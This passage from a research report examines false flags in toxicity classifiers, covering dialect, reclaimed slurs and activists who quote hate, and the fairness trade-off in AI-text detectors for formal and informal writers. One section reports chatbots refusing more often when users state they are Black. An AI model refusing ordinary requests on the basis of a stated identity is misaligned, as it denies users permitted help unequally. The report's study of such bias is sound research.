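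Much of the gap therefore comes from a few words, but similar treatment of those words can still burden one group more. The classifier trained on the largest collection also had a separate label for hate speech. It applied this label to 91.2% of African American English tweets with the "-a" word and 93.0% of white-aligned ones. The word appeared in about 2.25% of the first group's tweets and 0.15% of the second's, so its contribution to the gap in hate-speech labels was

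(0.0225 × 0.912) − (0.0015 × 0.930) ≈ 0.019.

The whole gap was 5 percentage points (11.1% against 6.1%), of which this word accounts for about 1.9. Other vocabulary or features of the dialect must explain the rest. Among tweets containing "bitch", the same classifier labelled those in African American English as hate speech 2.7 times as often as those in white-aligned English.

These percentages are not false-positive rates, because nobody had checked which tweets were abusive. The software that estimated dialect may also have relied on the words that triggered the classifiers, which would exaggerate the gap. Sap and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their race. Their classifiers were about 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive, a smaller gap than the one between dialects. Both teams had to assume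 that abuse was equally common in both groups' tweets.

Ghimire found a similar gap with toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard American English. But half of the African American English tweets scored below about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produced the higher average. Ghimire treated every tweet as harmless, but some of those high scores may have been correct.

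### What annotators know and believe

Annotators may mislabel a dialect because they don't understand it or because they look down on its speakers. In 2019, Sap and colleagues tested how knowledge affects labels by asking crowd workers about 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets, another also saw the likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the writer's likely race. Five workers judged each tweet in each condition. The table shows their answers for tweets in African American English.

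| What workers knew | "Yes, it could offend someone" | "Yes, it offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The writer's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Annotators who were given information about a tweet's dialect or its author's race were significantly less likely to think that the tweet could offend someone. Only information about race significantly reduced how often they took offence themselves. Since the tweets were the same, the labels must depend partly on what annotators know.

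The experiment doesn't establish which labels were right. Some workers may have corrected a misreading, while the researchers note that others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that telling annotators about race or dialect can instead encourage their prejudices.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined how raters' beliefs affect their ratings. In the study, 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts: five in African American English, five with anti-Black content and five with swearing. They also answered questions about their politics and values, including a scale of racist beliefs that measured resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality.

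People who scored higher on this scale were much less likely to call the anti-Black posts racist (a correlation of −0.57) but slightly more likely to call the posts in African American English racist (0.09). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in ratings that goes with racist beliefs, which is about a third for the anti-Black posts and under 1% for the dialect posts. None of the beliefs significantly predicted how offensive people found the dialect posts, and Black and white participants' offensiveness ratings of these posts didn't differ significantly.

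In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as somewhat more offensive and more racist, but some of these posts also contained slurs or swearing. In the first experiment, conservatives and people with traditional values had found swearing more offensive even when the post wasn't in the dialect. Annotators' prejudice therefore looks like a strong explanation for why classifiers miss racist abuse, but a weaker one for why they wrongly flag dialect. Unfamiliarity with the dialect is a better-supported explanation for the wrong flags, because giving annotators a single piece of information changed their labels.

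Choosing annotators carefully may not be enough to prevent dialect bias. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the smallest of Davidson and colleagues' five datasets, yet the classifier trained on it still flagged tweets in African American English as sexist about twice as often as tweets in Standard American English.

### Reclaimed slurs and mock insults

A reclaimed slur is a word that outsiders used against a group and that its members now use among themselves, often with pride or affection. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) discusses a related practice, "mock impoliteness", in which LGBTQ people trade insults to help one another cope with hostility.

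One study measured the toxicity of tweets by prominent American drag queens. According to Sabadin and colleagues, a significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The comparison does not give a false-positive rate, and it may combine scores that are too high for drag queens who use affectionate insults with scores that are too low for white nationalists who avoid crude words.

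HateCheck directly measures false flags on reclaimed slurs. To design it, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. They wrote 3,728 short texts, 1,165 of them harmless, and sorted them into 29 tests. Five annotators judged each text, and the researchers kept only those for which at least four agreed with the intended label.

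They tested two commercial systems, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two versions of the language model BERT. BERT-D was trained on the smaller of the two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues had studied, and BERT-F on the larger. The table gives the share of harmless texts each system flagged, followed by the share of hateful texts it caught.

| Texts | BERT-D | BERT-F | Perspective | SiftNinja |
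|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slurs | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Harmless swearing | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 79.4% | 41.3% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Rejections of hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Criticism that quotes a hateful statement | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| Criticism that refers to hate without quoting it | 70.9% | 70.2% | 81.6% | 20.6% |
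| Hateful texts caught | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |

The systems almost never flagged harmless swearing but flagged most reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. People often swear in harmless posts, so the data contains many swear words that aren't hateful. It contains far fewer slurs used affectionately, so classifiers learn to treat the slur itself as hateful.

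Results for individual words support this explanation. BERT-D passed 17 of 19 harmless texts with the "-a" form of the n-word, while BERT-F flagged all 19. Of the 15 harmless texts with "queer", BERT-D flagged all 15 and BERT-F flagged only 4. The two models share a design, so the difference must come mainly from their training data. In BERT-D's data, annotators could label a tweet offensive without labeling it hateful, and many did so for tweets with the "-a" form. Röttger and colleagues counted those tweets as non-hateful in training, which would train BERT-D to associate the word with non-hateful text.

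The good results on swearing apply only to hate-speech detection, because Röttger and colleagues used Perspective's score for attacks on identity instead of its general toxicity score. The general score had risen to 95% for "I saw his ass yesterday", so a toxicity filter could still flag harmless swearing that a hate-speech filter lets through.

### Activists who quote or reject hate

HateCheck also shows that classifiers can flag people who campaign against hate. People who answer abuse often have to quote or describe it, and Perspective flagged more than 80% of such texts. It wrongly flagged an even larger share of sentences that reject violence by negating a call for it. SiftNinja flagged far fewer, but it also missed 91% of hateful texts, so its low false-positive rates mostly reflect how rarely it flagged anything.

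Some of HateCheck's other non-hateful examples sound like protest slogans, such as "Death to all capitalists." HateCheck counts them as non-hateful because it defines hate speech as abuse of protected groups, such as those based on race, religion or disability. BERT-D flagged 64.5% of the texts that attack professions and other unprotected groups, BERT-F 40.3%, Perspective 37.1% and SiftNinja 1.6%. These flags were errors under HateCheck's definition, although a platform that bans all calls for violence might want to remove some of these texts.

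None of the 29 tests covers quoted scripture. A preacher who quotes a violent verse to reject violence may face a similar risk of being flagged, since texts that quote hate to criticise it have the same structure. But a classifier might recognise a famous verse, or be less likely to flag it because its wording is unlike online abuse.

### When the written rule is at fault

A classifier can correctly apply its developers' definition of hate speech and still flag harmless speech. According to Davidson and colleagues, some researchers have defined any use of the n-word variant ending in "-a" as hateful. A classifier trained on those labels would be correct under that definition when it flags a friendly greeting containing the word. Greater accuracy would make the classifier apply the definition more consistently, so the definition needs to change.

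Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity for Perspective requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions for annotators required only one of the two. An affectionate insult between friends might seem rude to an outsider without driving anyone away, so annotators following the instructions would label it toxic even though it doesn't meet the public definition.

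A platform can tell the two problems apart by asking its trained moderators to apply the written policy to a sample of flagged posts. The classifier is wrong about any post they would keep, and the policy needs review if they would remove posts that members of the community consider harmless.

### What debiasing has achieved

Dixon and colleagues tried to correct their classifier by adding harmless examples. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that mentioned the affected groups, enough for each term to bring its share of toxic comments into line with the average. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short.

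They then tested the classifier on sentences made from templates, such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything", with different group names in the gap. To measure how unequally it treated the groups, they calculated

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|,

where FPR is the false-positive rate for all the test sentences and FPRₜ is the rate for sentences with the term *t*. The result is 0 if every term has the same rate, and it grows as some terms attract more false flags than others.

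The added passages reduced this total by 29%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages increased it by 5%, so extra text alone did not help. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed (0.960 before and 0.959 after), and missed abuse also became more evenly spread across the terms. These results suggest that reducing false flags does not always worsen detection.

Dialect is harder to correct this way because it involves grammar and spelling as well as a short list of words. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses adversarial training instead. One part of the system learns to predict whether a tweet is toxic, while another, the adversary, learns to predict the tweet's dialect from the same internal representation. Training rewards the system for making the adversary fail, so the representation gradually loses information about dialect.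 Xia and colleagues report a substantial drop in false flags on African American English with little effect on hate-speech detection.

This method keeps the original labels, so if annotators called a harmless greeting offensive, the system still learns to reproduce that label, though with fewer clues to use. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* also lists work by Zhou and colleagues that corrects the labels, taking dialect into account. This addresses the cause more directly, but someone has to decide which label is correct.

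Sabadin and colleagues' objection to raising the threshold also applies to debiasing, since fewer flags on a group's speech may mean less protection for that group. Overall performance figures can hide this loss. Suppose a tenth of all abusive tweets are in African American English. If the detection rate for those tweets falls from 80% to 50% and stays at 80% for the others, the overall rate falls only to 77%. Developers would need to report the detection rate for each dialect to rule this out.

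### The end of Perspective and the move to language models

Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* and says it will not directly help users move to another service.

Researchers may never learn exactly why Perspective flagged some groups more than others. Jigsaw didn't publish who labelled the training data or how, so Hartmann and colleagues say outsiders can measure the disparities but can't explain them. Jigsaw also retrained the system without numbering its versions. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. Perspective's scores from 2019 may therefore be a poor guide to how it treated the same speech in 2026.

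Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections. Researchers will be able to use the archive to compare groups within those collections, but they will no longer be able to change one word in a sentence and see how the score changes. Hartmann and colleagues also caution that Perspective was not necessarily worse than competing tools, since its failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw was more open than its competitors.

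The likely replacements also have problems. Detoxify, a popular free classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, and according to its documentation it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. Guard models such as Llama Guard take a definition of harmful content as part of their instructions, so a platform can write a rule that allows reclaimed slurs. The results then depend on the wording of that rule, and Hartmann and colleagues note that people rarely track changes to it.

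Language models may also inherit errors from older classifiers. Developers have used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data. Hartmann and colleagues say this filtering disproportionately removes African American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs, and argue that it makes the resulting models worse at understanding the communities concerned. Some developers then graded the models with Perspective too, so the test could not show what the filter had removed.

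Recent results suggest that language models do not simply repeat the older pattern. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two chatbots, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began with a statement of identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others signalled identity only by being written in African American or Singaporean English.

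The chatbots refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never when the request was in dialect. The first result fits the earlier finding that classifiers react to the names of groups, while the second is the opposite of dialect's effect on toxicity classifiers. However, the experiment measured refusals, not judgements about whether a post was abusive. Each dialect appeared in only one short instruction, which the researchers wrote with help from a language model instead of native speakers.

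Language models used as moderators can still misread context. Sabadin and colleagues cite a test in 28 languages in which models had difficulty with subtle harms such as microaggressions. In their own test of five systems in eleven languages, none matched native speakers throughout.

### Separating biased labels from biased models

A classifier that wrongly flags a dialect may have learned from wrong labels, or it may have learned a misleading pattern from correct ones. To find out which, researchers would need a random sample of posts in several dialects, because selecting posts by searching for offensive words distorts the sample. Two groups of annotators would then label every post. One group would know the relevant dialect and see the surrounding conversation, and the other would be ordinary crowd workers who see only the post.

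The researchers would train the same classifier twice, once on each set of labels, and test both versions on new posts that the first group had judged harmless. The table gives a hypothetical result for 1,000 such posts in African American English.

| Source of flags | Posts flagged |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 200 |
| Classifier trained on crowd workers' labels | 300 |
| Classifier trained on the first group's labels | 80 |

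Here, better labels would prevent 220 of the 300 false flags. The other 80 would remain, so they would have to come from the classifier or from a shortage of suitable examples. The classifier trained on crowd workers' labels would also make 100 more false flags than the workers, so it would be amplifying their errors.

To find the cause of the remaining 80, the researchers could retrain the classifier with more harmless posts in the dialect, labeled by the first group. If the number fell sharply, the classifier had lacked examples. If it barely changed, they could train a different kind of classifier on the same data, and an improvement would suggest that the original design was at fault. At each step, they would also need to measure how much abuse in the dialect the classifier caught.

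People who know a dialect will sometimes disagree about whether a post is harmless. Researchers should keep these disagreements in the data instead of settling each by majority vote, and report results separately for posts on which nearly everyone agreed. If a classifier often flagged posts that nearly everyone considered harmless, disagreement about what counts as offensive could not explain those errors.

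## Whether robust detection requires flagging more innocent writers

Smirnov argues that an AI-text detector cannot catch output from new AI models without also flagging honest writers of formal prose, and calls these false positives "the price of out-of-distribution generalization". The argument combines mathematics with experiments on AI-text detectors. No study cited here has tested whether it also holds for manipulation detectors.

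### What a detector inherits and what it learns

Developers often build a detector from a language model already trained on ordinary text. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and developers train it further on labelled examples to compute a score from those numbers. Smirnov wanted to know what this further training adds.

The main experiments used ELECTRA, a small language model. Before ELECTRA had any training in detection, Smirnov averaged its representations of machine texts and of human texts separately, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Smirnov also found the direction along which human texts become more predictable. The two directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.79 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), so Smirnov calls the first one the typicality axis.

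A text's typicality is its position on the axis, s = h · d, where h is the text's representation and d is the axis's direction. If h = (3, 1) and d = (0.8, 0.6), then s = 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. Subtracting 3 × d from h leaves (0.6, −0.8), the part of the representation that typicality doesn't measure.

Smirnov split trained detectors in the same way, into an inherited part that uses typicality and a learned part that uses the remainder. On output from unfamiliar AI models, the inherited part had an AUC of 0.72–0.86, close to the whole detector's 0.844, while the learned part reached only 0.55–0.60. The learned part seems to pick up patterns specific to particular AI models, since it was right about three times as often as chance when identifying which of 11 models had written a text.

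Formal human prose falls on the machine side of the axis because AI models now write very predictable text. Smirnov compared texts of equal length and found that 74–98% of output from commercial models of 2025 was more predictable than the median text by a professional writer. Predictability also seems to cause the high detector scores. When Smirnov took 100 machine texts that a detector had caught and made them less predictable, 86 passed as human. A further test varied typicality and formality separately and found that typicality had 2.6 to 8.6 times as much effect as formality.

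The detector wrongly flags more human writing when it has to catch new models. To catch 90% of their output, the ELECTRA detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing from another collection. It had to flag only 13% when the human and machine texts came from the same domain.

### The missing denominator

The best test, as mentioned earlier, compares how likely a machine and a person are to produce the text:

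Λ(x) = P(x | machine) / P(x | human).

A plain predictability score leaves out the denominator, which can reverse the order of two texts, as in this hypothetical example.

| Text | P(x given machine) | P(x given human) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contract clause | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 1 |
| Machine-written restaurant review | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³³ | 1,000 |

The ratio correctly ranks the review as more machine-like than the clause, but the numerator alone ranks the clause far higher because its probability is ten billion times higher.

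Some detectors correct for this. Binoculars, for example, uses two related language models and computes

B(x) = log perplexity of the text / log cross-perplexity.

Cross-perplexity measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other at each point in the text. In a formulaic passage, perplexity and cross-perplexity are both low, so their ratio need not be low. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Fast-DetectGPT similarly compares the words on the page with alternatives a model might have generated.

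Smirnov tested how often each score rated a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one. A score unaffected by formality would do so half the time.

| Score | How often the formal text scored higher |
|---|---|
| Rank of each word among the model's predictions | 90.7% |
| Share of words that were the model's top prediction | 87.0% |
| Plain predictability | 67.5% |
| Binoculars | 45.4% |
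| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.8% |

As Smirnov gradually restored the denominator in one score, this figure fell from 78% to 51%, which strongly supports the explanation. But Fast-DetectGPT's 32.8% means that informal writers usually got the higher score, so a correction that protects academics could expose people who write casually to being flagged.

### Three propositions and their premises

Smirnov proves three propositions about detectors that judge human texts by typicality alone. They assume that:

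- a human text's score depends only on its typicality and never falls as typicality rises, whoever wrote it;
- formal writers exceed any given level of typicality more often than informal writers;
- machine text and formal human text overlap on the axis;
- other features can separate the two when the AI model is familiar.

Not every proposition needs every premise. In plain words, they state:

1. **Rescaling scores or moving the threshold cannot make the detector equally fair to formal and informal writers.** At any given detection rate, the false-positive rate of each group is already fixed. Only a rule that flags texts at random would treat the groups alike.
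2. **The overlap sets a minimum number of false flags.** If the detector catches a share *t* of machine texts, it must flag at least *t* − δ of formal texts. Here δ is the largest difference that any rule based on typicality could produce between the shares of machine and formal texts it flags.
3. **Reducing false flags below that minimum requires information other than typicality.** On familiar AI models, the remaining features are enough to do this and still detect machine text.

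For example, if δ is 0.3, a detector that catches 90% of machine text must flag at least 60% of formal writing. If δ is 0.9, the minimum is zero.

The propositions follow from their premises, but they don't show that real detectors meet those premises. One direction in the representation was enough to reproduce the detector's performance on familiar texts, but unfamiliar texts required between three and ten. Describing a detector as using only one quantity is therefore least accurate for the new AI models that the argument is about.

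The propositions do not rule out some other feature that also works on new models. Ruling that out depends on Smirnov's finding that the learned part transfers badly. The broader claim is that any training method that removes a detector's reliance on typicality must make the detector less general. Smirnov accepts that this claim "is not a theorem".

### Six kinds of fix

Smirnov tried six kinds of fix. The table gives one result for each, but the rows differ in detector, threshold and human texts, so results can be compared only within a row.

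| Fix | False flags on formal writing | AUC on unfamiliar models |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract typicality when scoring a text | 5.5% to 4.7% | Almost unchanged |
| Erase the axis from the representation | Up 10.7 points | Almost unchanged |
| Train for features that hold across AI models | 4.6% to 4.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Penalise scores that follow typicality | 40% to 98% | About 0.9 to between 0.04 and 0.21 |
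| Train against an adversary that looks for typicality | 21% to 32% | 0.76 to 0.16 |
| Remove the axis during training | 0.2% to 2.5% | Almost unchanged |

An AUC of 0.04 is worse than guessing, because it means that the detector nearly always scored machine text below human text.

The penalty failed because it only forced the overall correlation between score and typicality to zero. A detector can achieve that while still scoring formal writers high as a group, if the correlation within groups cancels the correlation between them. Smirnov then applied the penalty within each group separately, but this also failed because the harm came from the difference between the groups' average scores.

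Two fixes reduced false flags by less than one percentage point without weakening detection. One of them, which looked for features common to all AI models, did not work reliably elsewhere. With that method, the share of new models' output that another detector, RoBERTa, caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 87% to 10%. The false-flag rates also had little room to improve, because they started at about 5% under a threshold for familiar AI models. False flags are a much larger problem with new models, where the same method reduced ELECTRA's rate only from 91% to 88%.

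Combining detectors did not help Smirnov either. The best combination of eight flagged 17.8% of formal texts, while the best single detector flagged 7.6%. By contrast, *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) describes a combination that was more robust and flagged fewer academic texts. Its data did not include students' language backgrounds, so it is unclear which writers benefited.

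### How the result changes with the test

Smirnov's other results show how much the 69% figure depends on the machine text and the underlying model. Each row below shows what it takes to catch 90% of the machine text, using ELECTRA unless the row names another model.

| Machine text to catch | Formal human writing flagged |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar models, using RoBERTa | 76% |
| Unfamiliar models | 68% |
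| Unfamiliar models, using DeBERTa | 45% |
| Recent commercial models | 22% |
| Unfamiliar models, with human text from the same domain | 13% |
| News articles, which differ in subject from the human text | 2% |

Even a rate of 22% would be unacceptable in a school. But the overlap ranges from 2% to 76%, which suggests that it depends heavily on the comparison, so no single rate can be what robust detection requires.

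Thresholds matter just as much. One detector flagged 46.5% of texts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, at its default setting, but none at the threshold that caught 90% of familiar machine text. When Smirnov set the thresholds of eight detectors to allow a 5% false-alarm rate on informal writing, the four strongest flagged 71–98% of formal essays and the other four flagged 2–12%.

Smirnov also compared 56 detectors in public use. Those that ranked unfamiliar machine text well tended to flag formal writers more often. The correlation between transfer and fairness was −0.85, and no detector scored above 0.85 on transfer and also above 0.5 on fairness. This is the broadest evidence for the trade-off, but Smirnov excluded 20 detectors that were weak on both measures, and that exclusion alone could create a negative correlation.

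Suppose 80 detectors fall evenly into four groups: strong on both transfer and fairness, strong only on transfer, strong only on fairness, and weak on both. Transfer and fairness are then uncorrelated. Removing the 20 detectors that are weak on both produces a correlation of −0.5, because every remaining detector that is weak on one measure is strong on the other.

No detector was strong on both transfer and fairness, and the exclusion can't explain this because it removed only weak detectors. This finding is more convincing than the correlation, but it depends on where Smirnov set the cutoffs. Fakespot had a transfer score of 0.995 and a fairness score of 0.4955, so it missed the fairness cutoff by less than 0.005.

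Poor training data may cause some of detectors' difficulty with unfamiliar text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found that human abstracts in some popular test collections kept the line breaks of the original PDF files, while machine abstracts did not. Changing only the line breaks in machine abstracts reversed 20–27% of one detector's correct decisions. Standardising the formatting before training reduced the gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar text from 0.32 to 0.22.

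A detector trained on cleaner data might therefore learn more features that work on new AI models. Voznyuk and Grabovoy's result suggests that the weakness of the learned part may not be permanent, but it does not show that Smirnov's detectors would improve in this way or that formal writers would benefit.

The Czech study *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that current detectors can work without relying on perplexity. This is evidence that detection doesn't always depend on perplexity, but Smirnov's claim is about a detector's internal measure of typicality.

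### What normalised scores give up

Binoculars doesn't favour informal writers over formal ones, but Smirnov found that it caught only 15.9% of text from unfamiliar models, while a classifier trained on a language model's representations caught 96.6% at the same false-alarm rate. If that gap held everywhere, normalising the score would only replace false flags with missed machine text.

Other tests give very different results. Kirichenko cites a study by Hans and colleagues in which Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's output while flagging 0.01% of human texts. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) reports that Binoculars caught 75.5% of unaltered machine text at a threshold set to flag 0.1% of human texts. On a larger mixture that included deliberately altered text, it caught 41.3% with one pair of language models and 0.7% with another. The drawbacks of normalisation therefore depend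 greatly on which models calculate the score.

Cui and colleagues designed their own detector, NormDetect, to keep false flags low in every section of a website. It works in four steps:

1. Clean up characters that may disguise the text.
2. Calculate the Binoculars score and eight simple statistics, including text length and how evenly surprise is spread through the text.
3. Use the statistics to calculate a second score, with a separate formula for each section, such as news, poetry or recipes.
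4. Combine the two scores.

After putting both scores on the same scale, the detector computes

final score = (1 − κ) × Binoculars score + κ × section score.

Cui and colleagues used training data to choose the κ that caught the most machine text while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 0.5% in each of five test portions. They set the final threshold on 3,000 separate human texts. They used a further 7,521 human texts as a check, requiring the upper 95% confidence limit of the false-positive rate to be at or below 1% in every section.

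| Detector | Machine text caught | Human texts flagged, of 7,521 | Passed in every section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 41.3% | 7 | Yes |
| Binoculars with cleaned text | 50.5% | 7 | Yes |
| NormDetect | 55.5% | 8 | Yes |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.3% | 21 | No |
| DeBERTa, trained on labelled examples | 82.8% | 7 | No |

Cleaning the text helped Binoculars catch more altered machine text without flagging more human texts. NormDetect caught slightly more of the altered text and flagged one more human text.

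Fast-DetectGPT failed the check on poetry and Reddit posts. This fits Smirnov's finding that Fast-DetectGPT tends to score informal writing higher, although poetry is not always informal. When Cui and colleagues adjusted NormDetect to flag 21 human texts as well, the two detectors caught nearly the same share of machine text.

DeBERTa's result is the most surprising because it caught far more machine text than NormDetect with one fewer false flag. It failed because its upper limit in one section was 1.20%, which two false flags among the 521 human reviews would produce. That is weak evidence that it treats reviewers unfairly. A larger sample could show whether it must miss more machine text to protect them.

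These results do not refute Smirnov. The training and test texts came from the same 11 AI models, so the experiment did not test transfer to new ones. The sections also group texts by genre, not author, so a low flagging rate for reviews could hide a higher rate for reviewers who write in a second language. With two other scoring models, NormDetect lost its advantage over Binoculars once both detectors flagged the same number of human texts.

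Other ways of measuring unpredictability may wrongly flag different writers. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) presents a detector that tracks how uncertainty changes through a text. In biomedical questions and answers, human texts full of technical terms resembled machine text, so the paper warns of more false flags on technical writing.

### Labelling formal writing as human

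After Smirnov trained a detector on formal texts labelled as human, it flagged 42% of formal essays, down from 68%, when set to catch 90% of text from new AI models. This is a large improvement, but the detector is still unusable for accusing students.

Reducing false flags for one group sometimes increased them for another. Adding only essays by English learners raised the false-flag rate for formal essays from 68% to 72%. Adding both kinds of essays brought the rates to 50% for formal essays and 17% for learners' essays. A more aggressive method reduced the rate for formal essays to 14% but raised it to 80% for learners' essays.

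These shifts result from particular training methods. Under Smirnov's propositions, harm need not move from one group to another when a detector can learn from labelled examples of both. In another experiment, a few dozen formal texts removed the bias from a simple classifier without reducing detection on unfamiliar models, though Smirnov again found that other groups needed their own examples.

The size of the underlying model may matter too. A detector built on the much larger Llama 3 8B flagged 61% of *New York Times* articles at its default threshold. Changing the threshold to catch 90% of machine text reduced this to 16%, and changing it to catch 80% reduced it to 5%. Smirnov acknowledges that the premise about typicality does not hold for this detector's final scoring step. But the larger model did not fully solve the problem, because formal student essays remained over-flagged even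 when Smirnov trained a new final step with labels for them.

Ozaman attributes most of the failures on Kazakh to fixable causes, including thresholds that had not been set using local human writing. Local examples solved much of the fairness problem, but the detector trained on Kazakh still did worse on text from AI models built for the language.

Among systems that look for attacks, the closest result comes from PIGuard, the prompt-injection detector described earlier. Adding harmless sentences to its training data reduced false flags and slightly increased detection, which is evidence against a general rule that catching more attacks requires flagging more harmless text. However, its developers did not test whether it could recognise a type of attack left out of its training.

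### Commercial detectors

Commercial detectors provide the strongest practical evidence that robust detection doesn't have to flag many more innocent writers. In tests by Jabarian and Imas, the commercial detector Pangram had error rates near zero and was the only detector to meet a 0.5% cap on false positives without losing accuracy.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai in 2026. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, all from before 2022, by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three recent AI models wrote 297 passages from ordinary requests and another 297 in the style of these writers.

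| Detector | Human passages flagged | Ordinary AI passages missed | AI passages in an author's style missed | Such passages missed in science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the scientific passages, and Originality.ai flagged one of 165. So predictable formal prose doesn't have to attract many false flags. Most of Originality.ai's errors were on fiction, where it flagged 16 of 165 passages.

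The main drawback was that the detectors missed about a quarter of the machine-written science that followed an author's style. Some of these were verdicts of "Mixed", which Epoch AI counted as misses. Counting them as detections would reduce Pangram's overall miss rate on such text from 10% to 6%. Epoch AI tested only the default settings, so it is unknown how many scientists the detectors would wrongly flag if they were adjusted to catch 90% of these passages.

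Pangram's success may depend on the fix that Smirnov identified. Its developer says it repeatedly finds human texts that the detector mislabels as AI and adds similar ones to the training data. Outsiders can't tell which groups of writers these additions cover. They also don't know whether the detectors had trained on output from the AI models in Epoch AI's test, so the near-perfect results on ordinary AI text may not show that the detectors work on text from unfamiliar models.

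Even if the human-written passages were independent, finding no false flags in 495 of them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The passages came from established writers, so the test provides little evidence about students or English learners.

More accurate detectors tend to be fairer on student essays. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, found a correlation of −0.49 between AUC and estimated bias, but with only 16 detectors, this falls just short of significance at the 5% level. This finding does not contradict Smirnov's result, because Stowe and colleagues studied bias by student background, not performance on unfamiliar AI models.

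*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) compares three detectors. GPTZero, the most accurate, flagged none of 72 human-written abstracts. But after AI models had improved the abstracts' readability, it rated 18 of 72 versions by authors in non-English-speaking countries as entirely machine-written, compared with 8 of 72 by authors in English-speaking countries. The less accurate detectors showed no significant difference between the two groups.

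GPTZero might have been biased, or the AI models might have changed the non-native authors' abstracts more. The difference in average scores was only modestly significant (p = 0.036), and each abstract appeared in two edited versions, so the scores were not all independent. Still, a detector that is fair to unedited writing may be unfair to people who use AI to correct their writing.

### An older result from image recognition

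Researchers had already found a conflict between robustness and equal treatment in image recognition. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, studied adversarial training, which prepares a classifier for images that someone has slightly altered to fool it. The training looks for the most damaging small change δ to each image and minimises the resulting error:

minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with δ no larger than ε.

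Here f(x + δ) is the classifier's answer for the altered image, y is the correct answer, L measures the error and ε limits the size of the change.

| Image | Error with ordinary training | Error after adversarial training | Error on altered images after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

With ordinary training, the classifier got every altered image wrong. Adversarial training made it more accurate on altered images of both cats and cars, but the improvement was much larger for cars. It also caused far more new mistakes on unaltered images of cats than on those of cars.

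Xu and colleagues explain this with two classes, one more spread out than the other. Suppose the compact class has an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The best boundary is at about −0.34, which misclassifies 5% of the compact class and 12% of the spread-out class. If an attacker can move each example by 1, the most robust boundary is at about 0.24. With that boundary, errors on unaltered examples fall to 1% for the compact class but rise to 19% for the spread-out class.

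The shift happens because the attack effectively brings the two classes' averages closer together, and the classifier favors the class whose examples cluster more tightly around their average. This happens even when both classes have the same number of examples and the boundary is the best possible.

Adversarial training can produce smaller gaps than these. Xu and colleagues proposed limiting how far each class's error could exceed the average. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) also reported a significant improvement. However, *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) described the fairness of such classifiers as still unsatisfactory despite several attempts to improve it.

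The comparison with text is loose. Cats and cars are categories an image classifier has to recognise, whereas formal and informal writers both belong to the category "human". A new AI model also differs from a small change to an image. The image studies show that the best average defence can be worse for some groups, but they don't estimate how many writers a text detector must flag.

### Which trade-offs are unavoidable

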